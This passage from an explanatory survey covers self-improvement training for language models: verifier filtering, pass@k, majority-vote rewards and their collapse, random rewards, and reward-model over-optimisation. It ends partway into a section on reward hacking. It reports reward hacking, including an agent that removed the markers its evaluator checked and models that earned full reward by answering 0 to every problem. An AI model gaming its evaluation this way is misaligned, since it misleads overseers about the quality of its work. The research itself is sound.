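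After this training, two models with 7 billion weights gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points on maths tests, although they had practised only on code. Models that other teams had trained on human-written coding tasks gained only 0.65 points in maths. Larger models gained more overall: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

"Zero data" refers only to the practice tasks. The models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code, and could not have written a valid program without it. Python also checks only the answers, and a version based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote reasoning that raised safety concerns for the researchers.

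### When filtering improves on the starting model

Filtering does not always make a model better. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out when it does for linear regression. Their verifier has its own estimate of the correct rule and accepts a synthetic example if it lies close enough to what that estimate predicts. After one round of retraining on the accepted examples, the model's expected squared error has three parts:

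synthetic variance + verification variance + verification bias

The synthetic variance comes from training on a limited number of examples, and it shrinks towards zero as that number grows. The verification variance is the part of the original model's random error that remains after filtering. The verification bias comes from mistakes in the verifier's rule. Filtering therefore helps if the loop accepts enough examples and the verifier's bias adds less error than the filter removes.

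If the loop continues, the model converges to the verifier's rule, right or wrong. Suppose the true value of some number is 0 and a model estimates it at 0.5. The model produces examples scattered around its estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier accepts those within 1 of −0.2, and their average becomes the new estimate. With unlimited examples, the estimate changes as follows:

| Round | Estimate (true value 0) |
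|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.14 |
| 3 | −0.18 |
| Long run | −0.20 |

The model's estimate is almost exactly right after one round and then gets worse, though it still ends closer to the truth than it began. With a verifier centred on −0.6, it would end farther from the truth than it began. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the estimate converges but not where it ends. Without a verifier, the estimate would stay at 0.5.

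Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a program that draws handwritten digits. They trained the program on only 500 real images and its verifier on 60,000. In each round, they retrained the program on the 10% of its own drawings that the verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the program scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a program trained directly on all 60,000. The verifier's accept-or-reject decisions alone had transferred much of what it had learned to the program. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed.

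Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, consider a verifier with no bias, which accepts an answer if it lies within a distance δ of the truth. They add random noise of size σ to the model's answers, much as sampling adds randomness to a language model's. When the model retrains all its weights and δ is well below σ, one round multiplies the squared error inherited from the original model by a factor proportional to

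(δ/σ)⁴

Halving δ therefore cuts the inherited error to about a sixteenth. The noise is necessary for this because, when the model's answer to a question is too high, the accepted answers are mostly those that the noise pushed down, and training on them corrects the error.

If the noise is smaller than δ, and δ is smaller than the model's typical error, filtering has almost no effect. The model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already gets right. A loop therefore needs variation even when its check is perfect. Too much noise is also harmful, because few answers pass and those that do make the training set noisier.

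A stricter check can also make the result worse. Developers often save memory by retraining only some of a model's weights. Errors in the other weights then act as extra noise in the accepted examples, and a very strict check leaves too few examples to average out that noise. The error is then lowest when the check is moderately strict.

Both analyses concern linear regression, where a single correct rule exists. Yi and colleagues point out that a language may have no single true model.

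### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Keeping every solution with the right final answer also keeps solutions whose mistakes happen to cancel out. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who studied leaky test suites) tests a stricter filter called Verified Self-Improvement. A solution must reach the right answer and pass three checks of its reasoning. A program recalculates the arithmetic and requires at least 80% of the steps it can read to be correct. It then looks for quantities that change without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people.

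In each of five rounds, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem and then trained on the ones that the filter kept. Accuracy on the test problems was:

| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Correct answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Correct answer and reasoning | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

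The stricter filter discarded about 34% of the solutions with correct answers, but the model trained on the rest did better. On MATH-500, which was not used in training, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 51.2% with the stricter filter and to 46.2% with the answer check alone. The results fit the theory of biased verifiers, since an answer check accepts the same kind of flawed solution with a correct answer every time.

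The evidence that the filter removes flawed reasoning in particular is weaker. The three reasoning checks passed 84%, 87% and 92% of the solutions with correct answers. If the checks were independent, 67% of these solutions would pass all three, and 66% did. If the checks were detecting the same badly reasoned solutions, their rejections would overlap more. They may be finding different kinds of mistake, but the rules are crude, and some of the rejections may be arbitrary.

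The evidence comes from a single author and one model, with no error bars. The model normally writes long reasoning, so the 2,048-token limit probably cut off many of its test answers. The training solutions were at most 1,536 tokens long, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

### Does the loop add ability?

A model that gets more questions right has not necessarily learned to solve new ones. It may simply give its best answers more often. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, helps to separate the two. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

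pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k at large k therefore approximates the share of problems that the model can solve at least occasionally.

Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. Its accuracy rises from 10% to 54%, but its pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 60%.

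Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks did better than their base models when allowed only a few attempts per problem (small k), but the base models overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The base model could also solve nearly all the competition problems that a trained model could solve.

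With so many attempts, a model can get a maths answer right by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

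They tried six reinforcement-learning algorithms, which gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 helped slightly, as did making the trained model's answers more random, but the base model still solved more questions at large k. They also argue that the trained model's reasoning was already among the base model's likely outputs, though that comparison used only two problems.

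### A test with an exact checker

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, asked the same question about a STaR-style loop with a perfect checker. The model sees two examples of a text transformation, such as turning full names into initials, and must infer a program that performs it. New tasks are easy to make by writing a random program and running it on some inputs. Inferring the program from the examples is hard, but an interpreter can check any proposed program exactly on further examples.

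Strozzi first trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in this small language. In each round, the model made eight attempts per task and then trained on its programs that passed. Strozzi used no larger model, so any new ability had to come from the loop.

Strozzi calls the result compounding if the gains accelerate, or if the trained model solves more than the starting model could with many attempts. Otherwise the loop only amplifies what the model can already do. In four independent runs, pass@8 rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second on easy tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 points on hard ones. No run accelerated. One run also measured what happens with more attempts:

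| Model and tasks | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, easy tasks | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| After two rounds, easy tasks | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Starting model, hard tasks | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds, hard tasks | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The starting model also beat the models from the other three runs at 64 attempts. On easy tasks, going from 8 to 64 attempts added 22 points for the starting model but only 8.5 for the trained model, whose attempts had become more alike.

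This is a small study by one author, with one model, one artificial language and only two rounds of self-training. It is good evidence that a perfect checker does not guarantee new abilities, but much weaker evidence about long training runs. Strozzi suggests that the result may have occurred because the loop does not reward exploration.

### Evidence that training can extend a model's reach

The main counter-evidence comes from ProRL, which trained a model by reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks. According to Strozzi, the trained model had a higher pass@k at every k and solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. It also solved graph-colouring puzzles larger than any in its training. Strozzi cautions that a success rate of zero may just reflect too few measurements. In the text-transformation experiment, the only task types the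 starting model never solved had at most five examples each.

Longer training alone is not enough. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose programming score dropped sharply when the researchers simply continued it. They restored progress by resetting the optimiser and the reference model, which is the earlier version of the model that the KL penalty pulls it towards. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites the criticism that many studies stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has time to find new ways of reasoning.

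Two other results conflict with a general narrowing. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights, and the model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its first-attempt accuracy kept rising. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% as first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The starting pass@256 of 94.5% supports them for most of the problems, but the rise is hardly evidence against new ability.

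Bangera and Gupta tested how well mistakes planted in a piece of reasoning could be detected from a model's internal activity, and found no clear improvement over 13 stages of training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in training and significant by the end. Neither result directly shows whether a trained model can solve problems that were previously out of reach.

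Gains and losses can also happen at the same time. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable, so the drop in the total hid the gains.

They attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the model's success rate is probably high enough for pass@256 to be close to 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2%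 to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. With no correct answers to reinforce, these updates can only make the failed answers less likely, which leaves more probability for others.

Yue and colleagues' result therefore seems to describe a common way of training, not a limit on every loop with an external check.

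### Problems the model never solves

Filtering can only select correct answers that the model produces. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, but that probability can be too small for the answer to appear during training. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a loop that makes eight attempts per round will take an average of about 125,000 rounds to reach its first success. Until then, it has no correct solution to that problem to train on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the model most needs new ways of reasoning on these problems. It proposes a curriculum that leads up to hard problems through easier ones.

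This can work because all of a model's answers come from the same weights, so practice on one problem can change its chances on another. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how such practice can make long problems solvable. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 1.6 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 1.5% of the time, and its pass@256 is about 98%.

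This model has gained a new ability by the pass@k test, although it could already do every step. The dispute over whether training adds abilities or only brings out existing ones is therefore partly about what counts as new. The change makes a large practical difference to a self-improvement loop, because the model now produces correct solutions to long problems and can train on them in the next round.

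Absolute Zero's reward for proposing tasks may help build such a path, since it favours tasks the model solves only some of the time. AlphaZero also has the advantage of search, which finds moves the network would rarely choose by itself, whereas loops like Strozzi's train only on answers the model can already sample.

Outside data can supply the missing solutions. Yue and colleagues compared a base model with a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained version did better at every k they measured, so the training did more than make the base model's existing solutions more likely. But this method requires a stronger teacher, and as Zhao and colleagues point out, the most capable models don't have one.

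## Loops in which the model judges itself

When there is no answer key, no program to run and no stronger teacher, the model can supply the feedback signal itself. The simplest way is a majority vote, in which the loop samples several answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. A loop can also reward confidence, such as the probability the model gave to its own answer, or ask the model to grade an answer.

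These methods often work for a few hundred training steps, sometimes as well as training on the true answers, even though a closed loop cannot gain facts about the world from its own output. Many of them then collapse.

### The generation–verification gap

Self-judgment can help only if the model tells its good answers from its bad ones better than chance. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Mind the Gap*. They sampled 128 answers per question, had the same model grade each answer, and kept those with good grades. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all answers, which is the gain from one round of filtering. For example, a model that is right half the time and accepts 80% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones has a gap of about 7 points.

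The size of the gap depends on the task. These are the results for the Qwen2 family on trivia questions and on Sudoku puzzles with a 4 × 4 grid:

| Model size (billion weights) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

A model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either, so there is almost no gap between how well a model answers trivia questions and how well it checks the answers. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models could check it. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen many examples of arithmetic being checked during pretraining, but very few of Sudoku being checked.

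On maths problems, stronger graders widened the gap, while stronger answerers narrowed it because their mistakes were harder to spot. Combining grading methods also widened the gap. For the 72-billion-parameter model, it was 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three methods, compared with at most 2.5 points for any single method.

When models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights trained repeatedly on the GSM8K answers they had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for large models as for small ones. Pass@k at large k also fell. One likely reason is that a model's judgment has systematic errors, which repeated filtering cannot remove.

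### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how a loop can improve without new information. In a process they call sharpening, training shifts a model towards the answers that score highest by its own measure, such as those it gives the highest probability.

Suppose a model writes answers of two words. It starts with "A" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten second words. It starts with "B" 40% of the time and then continues with one particular word 90% of the time. The most probable complete answer starts with "B" and has a probability of 36%, while each answer that starts with "A" has a probability of 6%. A program that always picks the most probable next word starts with "A" and so never finds the most probable answer. Sampling several complete answers and comparing their probabilities usually finds it, and training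 on the most probable sample teaches the model to write that answer nearly every time.

The weights already determined which answer was most probable, so training only removes the need to search for it. That search can take a great deal of computation for long answers. Calculating the probability of a given answer takes one pass through the model, but no known efficient method always finds the most probable answer.

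Sharpening improves accuracy only if the model's most probable answers are also more often correct. To test this, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This method was often more accurate than choosing the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning some of the models on the selected answers also improved those models. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the original model must also give good answers a reasonable probability, or the loop will need too many samples to find them. Reinforcement learning designed to explore unusual answers can relax this condition.

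### When a vote is better than a single answer

A majority vote also picks out an answer that the model already favours. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the standard formula for the chance that the majority of N samples is right, which for odd N is the sum of

C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N−k)

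over every k above N/2, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of N.

| Chance that one answer is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With two possible answers, voting helps when the model is right more than half the time and hurts when it is right less than half the time. With more than two, the correct answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

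These probabilities apply to each question separately, so average accuracy can be misleading. A model that is right 60% of the time on seven questions and 20% of the time on three has an average accuracy of 48%. With two possible answers and enough samples, voting raises this to 70%, because it gets the seven questions right and the other three wrong. If the model were right 60% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the other half, voting would leave the average at 50%.

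Training on votes should have the same effect. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the majority, with a KL penalty of strength β. If each round of training reaches the optimum, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with a probability of 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real updates are smaller, but the probability still approaches 100% if the answer stays in the majority and every update makes it more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and points out that it holds whether the answer is right or wrong.

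### Training on votes

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced in 2025, a model trains on the test questions, using its own majority answers instead of the answer key. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result in which TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 answers from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500. After training, the model's single answers were also more accurate on average than its majority vote had been before training.

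In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on three sets of maths problems. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems and earned a reward for each answer that matched the majority. With two of the training sets, its best accuracy on separate competition problems was about the same as when it was trained using the true answers, and roughly double the original model's.

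On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose just as quickly at first. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. These answers still earned the reward, because if all 32 answers to a problem are identical, they all match the majority. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes a similar case in which Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned the full reward.

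Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so checking the model on a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of DAPO, was enough to find a good place to stop.
- **Fixed labels.** The original model voted on every problem once, and training used those answers throughout. This was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy.
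- **Easier problems.** Training on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities delayed the collapse, and accuracy kept rising through three passes over the data.

Another remedy is to have the model also vote on a rephrased version of each question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that this kept the votes accurate in three Qwen models, while their accuracy fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. Rephrasing should help against mistakes caused by a particular wording, but a model that answers 0 to everything would still be rewarded, because its answers to both versions would match.

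In R-Zero (2025), one model writes the problems, so there is no fixed set of questions, and a second model trains on its own majority answers. He et al. explain that the first model earns the highest reward when the second is about 50% confident. This favours problems of useful difficulty, as in Absolute Zero, but Absolute Zero checks the answers with Python, while R-Zero has no check from outside the models. The majority vote is therefore less reliable on the problems that leave the most to learn than on easy ones.

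### Does every such loop collapse?

He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, again with DAPO. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty (how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform) | Slow decline |
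| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Low entropy, per token or over the whole answer | Repetitive text |

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so shorter answers tend to score higher. The entropy rewards are averages over tokens, so a model can raise them by padding its answer with predictable repetition.

To see whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training did not change whether the model's most probable answer was right. In two, the answer changed from wrong to right, and in one, from right to wrong. This is what the sharpening account predicts for a single problem.

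The model did not collapse within 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. With only 32 problems, the model can quickly settle on one answer to each, after which all its samples agree and there is nothing left to learn. This probably explains why test-time training is often stable, since many test sets are small, but it also means that the improvement soon stops.

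Training the model on 32 problems improved its performance on other competition problems, even though the majority answers to those 32 were almost all wrong. If training only strengthened the model's existing answer to each question, training on wrong answers should not have helped.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at whole updates instead of single questions. Reinforcement learning adds up the gradients from many questions and then changes one shared set of weights. In their measurements, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The rest came from the other questions in the batch.

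Correct labels tend to push the weights in a common direction, for example towards more careful calculation. Wrong labels do less damage if they push in unrelated directions. In a batch of B questions, the common part of the update grows in proportion to B. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the unrelated errors add up like a random walk and grow only as √(εB). A batch 16 times as large therefore makes the errors a quarter as large relative to the common part.

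Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing updates from different rewards with updates from the true answers. They measured the cosine of the angle between the average updates, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. For majority votes on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine was 0.997. It also stayed at about 1 when they reversed 20% of the true verdicts at random. When they reversed the same share but chose the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, it fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% this way, it fell to −0.13, which means the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

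This is the same distinction between random and systematic verifier errors, applied across questions. It also fits the eventual collapse, since a model that learns to answer 0 to everything makes the same mistake on every question, and the errors no longer cancel out.

The shared update can even correct a wrong vote. Of 134 difficult test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After Qwen3-4B-Base was trained for 20 steps on votes about other problems, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training on true answers still worked better, raising the accuracy of a 64-answer vote across MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give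 in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

The training runs were short and used only one model. Over nine of the steps, the errors of successive updates added up slightly faster than they would in a random walk, so a good direction at each step doesn't guarantee a good result after hundreds of steps.

### Models that check their own work

Asking a model to review its own answer, a seemingly easy way to use the generation–verification gap, gave disappointing early results. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) recount in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* that models often gave shallow criticism, and that their scores for their own work rose while accuracy stayed the same.

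Revision also has a cost that filtering doesn't, because the model can spoil a correct answer. If a share a of the answers is correct, and the model spoils a fraction c of those and repairs a fraction r of the rest, accuracy rises only if

(1 − a)r > ac

At 80% accuracy, a model that spoils a tenth of its correct answers has to repair more than 40% of its wrong ones.

Wu and Raghunathan tested Qwen3-8B on science questions that it almost never solved. Up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision by the untrained model raised accuracy only from 1.5% to 2.1%. A model can often find a flaw by comparing an attempt with a correct solution, even when it can't find the flaw otherwise. Wu and Raghunathan therefore trained a copy of the model that wasn't given the reference solution to produce the same criticism as a copy that was. With the trained critic, which no longer needed reference solutions,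 accuracy reached 21.0%.

They also used the critic in training. They started with a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning on hard maths problems. The model then practised revising its answers in response to criticism, and an answer key determined the reward for the final version. Averaged over two groups of hard problems, the results were:

| Further training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
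|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Revision with the model's own criticism | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Revision with the trained critic | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of extra steps brought no improvement. Even untrained criticism therefore helped, and it accounts for about four fifths of the gain on the first attempt. But the loop did not rely on the model's own judgment, because the criticism only gave the model something to try and the answer key decided what to reinforce. The trained critic's skill also came from outside solutions.

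### Random rewards

Two results seem to show that a model can improve without any judgment of its answers. In one, by Shao and colleagues (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards.

Gupta and Joshi report that most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. They also cite a finding that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark that could not have been in the training data. Both results support the explanation that the model already knew some of the test problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the official report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination.

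Clipping could also explain the gain, because it does not limit increases and decreases equally. Random rewards push each answer's probability up as often as down, but clipping usually stops GRPO from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by about 20% of its old value. A token at 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, but it can reach its lower limit of 72%. A token at 10% can reach both its limits, 12% and 8%. Over many updates, this asymmetry can favour whatever the model already tends to write. In Qwen2.5-Math, that includes solving maths problems in the style of program code, which happens to work well for this model.

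Researchers disagree about whether this bias is large enough to act as a training signal. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis that found it too small and also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

The starting model and the prompt also matter. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two starting models changed by different amounts when they trained on identical answers with random rewards. When researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. This held for OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The reward contained no information about correctness in either case, but the instruction could still bring out useful behaviour for training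 to strengthen.

The gains from random rewards suggest that some models perform well below their ability before training, so almost any push towards their usual habits raises the score. They are weak evidence that a loop can work without a good signal. Some of the gains from majority voting on Qwen2.5-Math might also have appeared with random rewards, which makes them weaker evidence for voting. But this effect doesn't explain all the gains from voting, because Wilson and colleagues found that in five other models, majority votes pointed in almost the same direction as true answers, while random rewards had no consistent direction.

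### Fine-tuning on unchecked samples

The other apparent counterexample is *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), which reports that models became better at programming after fine-tuning on their own samples, even though nothing checked whether the programs worked.

If samples are drawn from the model's ordinary probabilities, training on them should on average reproduce the same model, plus some sampling error. But sampling settings can act as a filter. Truncation, for example, excludes the least probable tokens. Suppose a program is 100 tokens long, and the model has a 1% chance at each token of picking a rare one that breaks the program. It writes a working program 37% of the time (0.99^100). If truncation removes all those rare tokens, every sample works, and a model trained on the samples learns to avoid the tokens that break programs.

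Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choices are, has a similar effect. It shifts probability toward the tokens that are already most probable. If the correct token has a probability of 60% and twenty wrong ones have 2% each, a temperature of 0.5 raises the correct token to about 98%. But if the correct token has 45% and a single wrong one has 55%, the correct token falls to 40%.

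Such settings select tokens without testing any programs, so a gain from unchecked samples is consistent with the sharpening account. The account holds only if the model's rare choices are mostly mistakes, which is plausible for code, where one wrong symbol can break a program. It may fail for tasks where the best answer is unusual.

The original model can also answer with the same settings, without any training, so fine-tuning has added something only if the new model beats the original at the original's best settings. Apparent gains can also come from learning the required answer format. Song and colleagues found that this was why two of their models, after one round of fine-tuning, scored higher than the filtered answers they had trained on. A gain from one round also does not show that a loop would keep improving. Once training has removed the rare tokens, another round has less to remove,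 and any useful rare choices are gone too.

### Does the signal have to come from outside?

Based on these results, some researchers argue that whether a system keeps improving or collapses depends on how much of its feedback comes from outside it. The rules of chess determine who wins regardless of what AlphaZero's network predicts, whereas a model that trains on votes among its own answers can change the votes. He et al. make a version of this argument, writing that a compiler or proof checker stays equally reliable as the model changes, while a self-generated reward shifts along with the model.

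The argument explains the timing of collapse well. Votes are a good signal at first because the model's answers reflect what it learned in pretraining, but the votes get worse as training makes the answers agree for other reasons. The success of fixed labels also supports the argument. These labels come from the original model's votes, which contain no more outside information than later votes, but training cannot change them.

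Fixed labels are harder to corrupt, but they may fit the model's current mistakes less well. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current one but reproduced much less of the update that true answers would produce.

A signal from outside the model is also not necessarily useful. Coin flips come entirely from outside the model but carry no information about correctness. A fixed verifier with a bias pulls the model towards the verifier's mistakes, as in the regression example of Yi and colleagues. Knowing a signal's origin therefore helps in judging whether training can corrupt it, but not whether it was accurate in the first place.

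A useful signal also doesn't always have to come from outside the model. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, using each model's own verdicts as the basis for its reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered, and true accuracy kept rising. Accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80% in a version of the 1.7-billion-weight model that already followed instructions well. He and colleagues count this as an external reward, because checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the solution. But the model did the checking, so the example fits better with the idea that a signal has to be accurate and hard for training to distort.

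The experiment covers only one puzzle, and a model could not check a medical diagnosis or a scientific theory just by redoing the arithmetic, as it can with the puzzle. The argument for outside feedback is much stronger for facts the model never learned, because the trivia results show almost no gap to exploit and voting cannot supply a missing fact.

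## When a loop exploits its signal or trains too long

A self-improvement loop can fail even when its signal comes from outside the model and is accurate at the start of training. In reward hacking, the score rises without a matching improvement in the work. For example, a modified agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that its evaluator looked for. Performance can also fall during long training even though the score still measures the task.

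### Why selection weakens a score

Selecting for a high score favours good answers but also answers that the evaluator happens to overrate, as with the best copies in the RandOpt experiments. If true quality and random error are independent and both follow bell curves, the real share of the winner's lead over the average answer is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that random errors of this kind exaggerate progress but cannot reverse it, because a higher score still means higher quality on average. They think quality falls mainly because training moves the model towards outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the evaluator's training data, so it learns to reward length. A model that trains on its scores then writes longer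 and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. Nobody would have noticed the mistake beforehand, because the original model rarely wrote such long answers.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect with reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the large model's labels for 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its score from the large reward model, which they called the gold score.

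They optimised in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program returns the one that the proxy rates highest. They used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new and the original output probabilities, to measure how far each method had moved the outputs. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly, from 2.4 with 1,000 answers to 3.2 with 60,000.

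If the original model has a gold score of zero, the score at distance d is about

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The entire gain is gone at twice the peak's distance with best-of-n, and at 2.7 times the peak's distance with reinforcement learning. The proxy's score kept rising past the peak, so a loop that used only this score would have no signal to stop.

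Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they were harder to over-optimise. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The experiment treats one reward model as the truth, so it leaves out the mistakes people make when they judge answers. But the curve's shape seems to hold more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. How the curve depends on the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*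 (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this amount without finding an explicit law for its effect.

### Reward hacking in recent models

The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their evaluators deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Current models can get around a test in ways its designers did not foresee.

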